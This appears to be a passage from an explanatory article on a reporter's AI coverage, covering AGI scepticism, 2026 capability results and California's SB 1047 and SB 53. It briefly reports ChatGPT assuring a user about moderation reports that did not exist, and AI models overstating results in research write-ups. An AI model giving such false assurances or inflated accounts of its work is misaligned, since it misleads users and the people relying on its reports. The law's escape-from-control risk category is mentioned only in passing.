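The agreeableness of chatbots also worries some people who doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2025) that the industry might be building digital "yes-men" rather than the next Einstein it hoped for. He thought language models were good at producing plausible answers but lacked the creativity to ask original scientific questions.

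He had already made the argument in Zeff's March 2025 TechCrunch story on AI leaders who doubted the boldest forecasts. The story contrasted them with chief executives who expected large language models to reach AGI within a few years. Kenneth Stanley, another of the sceptics, works on open-endedness, a field that tries to build systems that keep generating new and interesting ideas. Best of AI's *The AI leaders bringing the AGI debate down to earth*, a summary of the story, says that Stanley wanted algorithms to reproduce the subjective taste people use to decide which ideas to pursue. His position left room for hope, because several groups, including Google DeepMind, were already working on the problem.

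The argument about creativity is partly about how to define AGI, not just about when it will arrive. Most people do skilled intellectual work without ever posing an original scientific question, so a system could match them at their jobs and still fail Wolf's test. Zeff was careful to link creativity to superintelligence in his own post on the story. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year could come true on a modest definition even if Wolf is right, and it can also be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to his argument.

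Dario Amodei's remarks to Zeff about hallucination in May 2025 also combined two claims. The first, a comparison of models with people, was empirical, and he made it at an event for developers, whom Anthropic wanted as customers. The second, that hallucination doesn't stand in the way of AGI, depends mostly on how AGI is defined. Amodei had a reasonable case for it, since people make mistakes constantly and still count as intelligent.

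But the kind of error matters too. In the same month, ChatGPT was telling Brooks about moderation reports that didn't exist. A human support agent might get more facts wrong in a day but never assure a distressed customer that colleagues were reviewing a complaint nobody had filed. In a simple error count, that false assurance would count the same as a wrong date. ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, so the example doesn't refute what Amodei said about models in general, but it suggests that his comparison left out the errors people have most reason to fear.

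Zeff's complaint that OpenAI's Operator wasn't really autonomous was narrower still, because it concerned one product and the word companies liked to use for it. Executives at Instacart and eBay told him for the same story that they were thinking about Operator as a new platform. OpenAI could have answered his complaint by releasing a better browser agent, and his criticism of the old one would have remained correct even if AGI had arrived the following year.

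### The creativity objection in 2026

Wolf's objection became harder to defend in 2026. On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It establishes that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, is fundamentally harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step, whereas Brooks's formula had only ChatGPT's approval.

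A result from October is even harder to reconcile with the "yes-men" description. OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying very large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey noted that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. A system that could only repeat plausible opinions should have repeated that belief instead of producing a faster method.

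A version of the objection is still defensible, because Wolf's complaint was about asking questions, and people posed the VP ≠ VNP problem decades ago. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay that draws on Stanley's work, describes creativity as structured, guided by intuition and constrained by the logic of a field. Finding a proof that had eluded specialists for more than forty years looks creative by that description, since the prover has to decide which intermediate ideas are worth trying. The claim that language models can only handle questions with known answers now looks weak, but it is easier to defend the claim that they are poor at choosing which new questions deserve attention.

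*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides some of the best evidence for that remaining doubt. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

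The comparison slightly favors humans, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked, and most human researchers given the same budget might also have failed to come up with it. It also covers only one task. Even so, such a large gap on a problem with a measurable goal suggests that proving theorems and inventing research methods are different skills. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Hallucination is a long-standing problem, and it matters here because a laboratory can't rely on a researcher, human or otherwise, whose reports it has to redo.

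Doubts about the pace of AI progress have held up less well. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. When Zeff's story on the sceptics appeared in March 2025, the figure was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Operator's clumsiness did not mean that useful agents were many years away.

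METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks that are mostly software and have checkable answers, so it doesn't show that an agent can do a day of any office job unsupervised. The figure is also for a model that succeeds only half the time, so somebody has to check which attempts failed. Zeff's objection that an agent needing constant help isn't autonomous is therefore still a sensible test for each new product. It is too early to judge the executives' forecasts of AGI within "a few years" of March 2025, and people who define AGI differently could look at the same models in 2028 and still disagree about who was right.

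## Use of the reporting in debates over AI safety and law

Zeff's reporting for TechCrunch covered California's two attempts to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The first bill, SB 1047, would have regulated how developers tested and released those models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second, SB 53, became law a year later and deals mostly with disclosure, the subject of Zeff's stories about missing safety reports. The legislative papers on SB 53 trace the law to sources other than those stories.

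### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have been the first law in the country to make companies test large models for safety, according to Fortune (2024). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines for a model that caused death or serious damage could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

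The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta told lawmakers SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California". OpenAI argued that regulation belonged at the federal level. Aaronson, who had just spent two years on leave at OpenAI, replied in *In Support of SB 1047* that Congress was very unlikely to act soon. He also thought that people who found the idea of AI causing serious harm ridiculous had no reason to fear liability, since it would cost a company little unless such harm occurred.

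Nick Moran, a reader of Aaronson's blog, raised a better objection. The bill made developers partly responsible for versions of their models that other people had modified. Moran couldn't see how anyone could test for every change a stranger might make, and he thought the rule would in effect outlaw publishing a large model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aaronson more or less accepted that outcome for dangerous models. He argued that if anyone could strip out a model's safeguards in a day and use it to start a pandemic, the developer shouldn't have published it. His argument is convincing when the developer knows about the danger, but less so when nobody is sure what a modified model could do.

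Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, fearing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models would give people a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Zeff's explainer on the bill, *California's legislature just passed AI bill SB 1047* (2024), appeared on 30 August, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The rest of its headline was about why some people hoped he wouldn't. Zeff returned to the bill in an interview with Wiener, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025), published on 23 September. In its opening lines he called the bill "controversial" and Silicon Valley's campaign against it "fierce", and recalled that a hacker house (a shared home for programmers) had celebrated with an "SB 1047 Veto Party". The first headline gives prominence to the bill's opponents and the second is friendlier to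 its author, so it is hard to argue from the headlines that Zeff had picked a side.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations, which they published in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as enacting them. On 8 September Anthropic endorsed the bill, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for one.

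OODA Loop's short brief *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement "a rare and major win". The brief seems to reuse TechCrunch's report, but its opening does not name a reporter, so the phrase is better credited to TechCrunch than to Zeff.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe them, such a company must:

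- publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and guards against them, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments and the part outside testers played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or much sooner if lives are in immediate danger;
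- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for using it.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

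The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists ways lawmakers weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They dropped yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also made the assessments of internal models confidential, although an earlier draft had required companies to publish them.

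Trade groups still thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a "paperwork error". For a company large enough to face the strictest duties, it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Such a company may worry more about the embarrassment of breaking its own published rules, but that depends on somebody noticing. SB 53 leaves the checking mainly to the state's attorney general, whistleblowers and outsiders who read the documents closely, including reporters. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which outline a system for independent audits of AI.

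### What it would have changed in the cases Zeff covered

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer choose the definition that suits it. But outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power was used. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that analysts thought only a few models had crossed the law's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They also warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models that stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's latest models already fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

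For a model above the law's threshold, the law would deal fairly well with the delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report is due by the time a developer makes the model available for others to use, whatever label the developer puts on it. A grace period could easily have weakened this requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, for a hearing on 16 July, the bill would then have given a developer 30 days to correct a first, unknowing violation without a fine. Trade groups later asked for at least 60 days. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launch, within either period.

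The law is weaker on content. It sets no standard for how a company must test, and a company can black out trade secrets or details that might endanger public safety, as long as it describes what it removed and why. A thin report could comply. A company may also loosen its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to consider matching a rival's risky release would probably have been legal under these rules.

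The law doesn't cover most of the harm to chatbot users in Zeff's stories. The committee's analyses mention flattery and sycophancy, but only as background to the danger of mass persuasion. The definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, so a thousand separate delusional spirals like Allan Brooks's wouldn't meet it. The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, so they would have done little for an OpenAI economist who thought the company was hiding bad news about jobs.

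Anthropic's letter supporting the bill comes closest to the argument that critics draw from Zeff's reporting. The company wrote that without a law, competition might tempt labs to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This is useful testimony because Anthropic competes with those labs, but the company also had an interest in the bill. It already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law would add little to its burden while holding its rivals to the same practices.

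### Did lawmakers use his stories?

Neither of the two committee analyses relies on Zeff or TechCrunch to make the case for SB 53, although both set out that case at length, with footnotes. They cite the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, NBC News, Time and Forbes.

The committee addressed Zeff's main subject when it observed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth depending on the developer", but it gave no source. It took its evidence from cards that companies had published. The July analysis quotes a passage from Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had arrived late, by way of the working group's report. Google had written that the model was strong enough at cyberattacks to pass an "early warning" threshold. The analysis also repeats the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Lawmakers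 could see from that comparison why disclosure might matter, even without a story about GPT-4.1.

Somebody on the committee's staff may still have read Zeff's articles, since people don't cite everything that influences them. His GPT-4.1 story came out three months before the July hearing, but so did a lot of other criticism of the labs, so the timing doesn't show whether his story had any influence. His interview with Wiener can't have affected the law's wording, because the Legislature had already passed the bill.

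In his post supporting SB 1047, Aaronson recommended a TechCrunch article to readers who wanted a "very basic explainer". Zeff's article of 30 August would fit, but Aaronson doesn't name the author, so his recommendation can't count as a citation of Zeff. Even if he meant that article, he would have been praising its clarity, since he made his own arguments for the bill.

The citations that clearly concern Zeff's work come from other writers and news sites, and most of them repeat a fact or a quotation. Landymore reused Steven Adler's remark about OpenAI's support staff. Reece treated the absence of a GPT-4.1 card as fact and added that he found it worrying, but neither writer argued for a particular law.

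The public objections to these stories were mainly to what Zeff's sources had said. Ion Stoica attacked the Cohere-led study of LM Arena, and OpenAI's spokesperson answered the complaints about economic research by pointing to the team's growth. Neither identified a mistake in Zeff's reporting. Pointing out a misquotation or a fact he left out would be a stronger challenge.

### From "advocacy" to "propaganda"

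Zeff's story about OpenAI's economists became harsher as other sites retold it. WIRED's headline was guarded, with one staff member "alleging" that the company's research was "drifting into AI advocacy". The subheading attributed the wider complaint to four sources and gave OpenAI's response. Tom Cunningham's own phrase in his farewell message was "de facto advocacy arm".

The technology site Futurism, in a passage that CleanTechnica quotes, turned this into a claim that the team was acting like its employer's "propaganda arm". That is a much more serious charge against Cunningham's former colleagues than advocacy, because propaganda suggests an intent to mislead. Advocacy can be honest, and plenty of economists do it openly for think tanks and trade unions.

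CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* then went further. Its headline presented a drift as a settled practice and one man's message as the view of several researchers. WIRED had reported at least two departures, but Cunningham's was the only farewell message in these accounts. The article also suggested a motive, that bad news about jobs might hurt a stock-market listing valuing OpenAI at $1 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable, but CleanTechnica offered no evidence that concern about the listing had influenced any decision about research.

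To its credit, CleanTechnica quoted WIRED's headline and subheading in full, including OpenAI's response, so a careful reader could see how much the wording had changed, though not someone who saw only the new headline on social media. Zeff isn't responsible for CleanTechnica's wording, and anyone citing the story as evidence should go back to what WIRED's sources claimed.

### A study that excluded journalism

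Wang and colleagues, by contrast, excluded media reports, leaks and outside analysis when they scored companies on their White House commitments. For fairness, they counted only what a company had deliberately and directly disclosed. Each company therefore controls its own score, because it can earn a point by publishing the evidence, and a company that attracts a lot of reporters isn't at a disadvantage against one that nobody investigates.

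The rule also makes the scores easier to check. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, each supplying a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Anonymous claims like those in Zeff's stories would have made this much harder, because the scorers would first have had to decide whom to believe.

The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and would have excluded Zeff's 2025 stories even if they had appeared earlier, so the absence of those stories is not a judgement on them. The researchers did discuss journalism as earlier research, noting that their findings largely agreed with an MIT Technology Review article for which a reporter had asked the companies how they were keeping their promises.

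Even a later study using the same rules might have missed the GPT-4.1 case. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked only at each company's flagship, and OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't one.

The larger problem with relying on disclosures is that a company can earn credit for a good policy while doing something that undercuts it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this. They gave Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta also could not have lost the point over the chatbot rules that Reuters exposed eight months after the cut-off, because the study's method relied on what companies chose to disclose and Meta had not disclosed them.
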